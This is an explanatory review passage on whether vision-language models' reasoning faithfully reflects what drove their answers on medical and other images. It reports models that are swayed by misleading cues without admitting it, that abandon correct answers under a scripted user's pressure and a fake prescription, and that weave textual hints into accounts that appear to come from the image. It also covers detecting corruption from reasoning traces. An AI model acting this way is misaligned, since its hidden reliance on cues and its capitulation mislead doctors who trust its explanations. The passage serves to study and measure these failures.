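In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2025) added cues to chest X-ray questions. The cues were a radiologist's false opinion, a leaked answer or a box on the image. According to Bhowal and colleagues, Moll and colleagues scored whether each explanation was clinically sound, acknowledged the cue that had influenced it and expressed suitable confidence. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and accuracy was a poor indicator of explanation quality.

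Whether a reader learns of a cue also depends on which text they see. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests, 2% to 19% of the reasoning traces did not mention the misleading sentence, compared with 10% to 93% of the responses written for the user. Companies often withhold the full trace, so a doctor may see only the response.

A model can explicitly reject a misleading cue and still abandon its correct answer later. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four VLMs 400 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns, in some conversations attaching a fake prescription with the opposite answer. In 915 conversations without any warning about fake documents, the model rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of them it later gave in. The rate was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B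 and 11% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

Some replies gave the prescription's answer but then stated that the prescription did not override the scan. The required format put the answer before a single sentence of explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. These replies show that an explanation can fail to match an answer, but they don't show whether an answer depends on reasoning written before it.

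Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that mention cues more often are also misled by them less often. Their main test used 50 pictures of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly without cues. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When misleading text accompanied the marks, the model was wrong 49 times, but only 6 of those explanations mentioned neither cue. The model therefore mentioned cues more often while making more errors. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text, so most still left out the marks.

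Asking the model to state its evidence and any cues first did not make its answers more accurate in this test. On 40 matched pictures, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39. Medical images might give different results, since a faint effusion is harder to see than a polygon's colour. However, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) also found that chains seldom mention subtle image cues, compared with explicit text.

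*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used pairs of everyday images that differed by one object. Some reasoning chains omitted an object whose removal strongly affected the answer, and others mentioned an object that hardly affected it. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects better than chains written before it. Researchers could adapt the test to medical images by erasing a lesion and checking whether the chain and the answer both change.

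### When the chain and the answer are both false

Kong, Fang and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Matters* (May 2026) that answers about general images contain invented objects more often when the chain of thought already contains some. They found no invented objects in the answers when the chain had none. They suggest that false claims "may propagate" from the chain to the answer.

The association would also appear if difficult images caused both errors. Suppose 20 of 100 images are hard. The chain and the answer each have an 80% chance of containing an invented object on a hard image and a 5% chance on an easy one, and neither affects the other. On average, 20 chains would then contain an invented object (16 for hard images and 4 for easy ones), and 13 of their answers (65%) would too. Of the 80 answers whose chains contain no invented object, only 7 (about 9%) would contain one.

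This simple example doesn't reproduce the finding that answers contain no invented objects after clean chains. But a long chain may list nearly everything the answer later mentions, so an object invented in the answer would already be in the chain. A model that settles on its answer early and writes the chain to fit would produce the same pattern.

To test whether the chain causes the error, researchers have to change the chain while keeping the image and question fixed. Yang and colleagues did this in ClinHallu by replacing stages of the chain, although the replacement text may reveal the answer. Kong and colleagues also trained models to assign the right answer a higher probability after a sound chain than after a damaged one. With the full method, the share of one model's image descriptions containing invented objects fell from 36.7% to 21.7%. Training on chains can help, but it changes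 the whole model, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the original errors.

### What a correct-looking chain is worth

A chain of thought is evidence that the model read the image only if the model would have been less likely to write it without reading the image. Fluency isn't enough, because Asadi and colleagues got equally convincing descriptions from models that had no image. A correct general statement, such as that an effusion blunts the angle at the base of the lung, is little better as evidence, because a model can produce it from the question alone.

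An independent reader can sometimes tell from the chain of thought that an answer has been corrupted. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a language model look for answers corrupted by a misleading sentence. With the full reasoning trace and guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. From the responses written for users, it caught at most 32%. If the false-alarm rate were also 5% there, the absence of an alarm would lower the odds of corruption by at most about 28% (0.68/0.95 ≈ 0.72).

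Readers have more trouble detecting that a model relied on text instead of the image when they don't know what cue to expect. In Sánchez Villegas and colleagues' tests, the whole problem was in the image, and the only text relevant to the answer was a misleading hint. Models trained to reason often worked the hint into a long, coherent account that appeared to come from the diagram. Ordinary models wrote shorter chains that more often contradicted the image, so their reliance on the hint was easier to detect.

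A specific, correct detail that the question doesn't suggest is better evidence that the model used the image. If a model asked only about an effusion also reports a fracture of the left seventh rib, and a radiologist confirms it, the model probably got that detail from the X-ray. Its answer about the effusion could still have come from something other than the X-ray.
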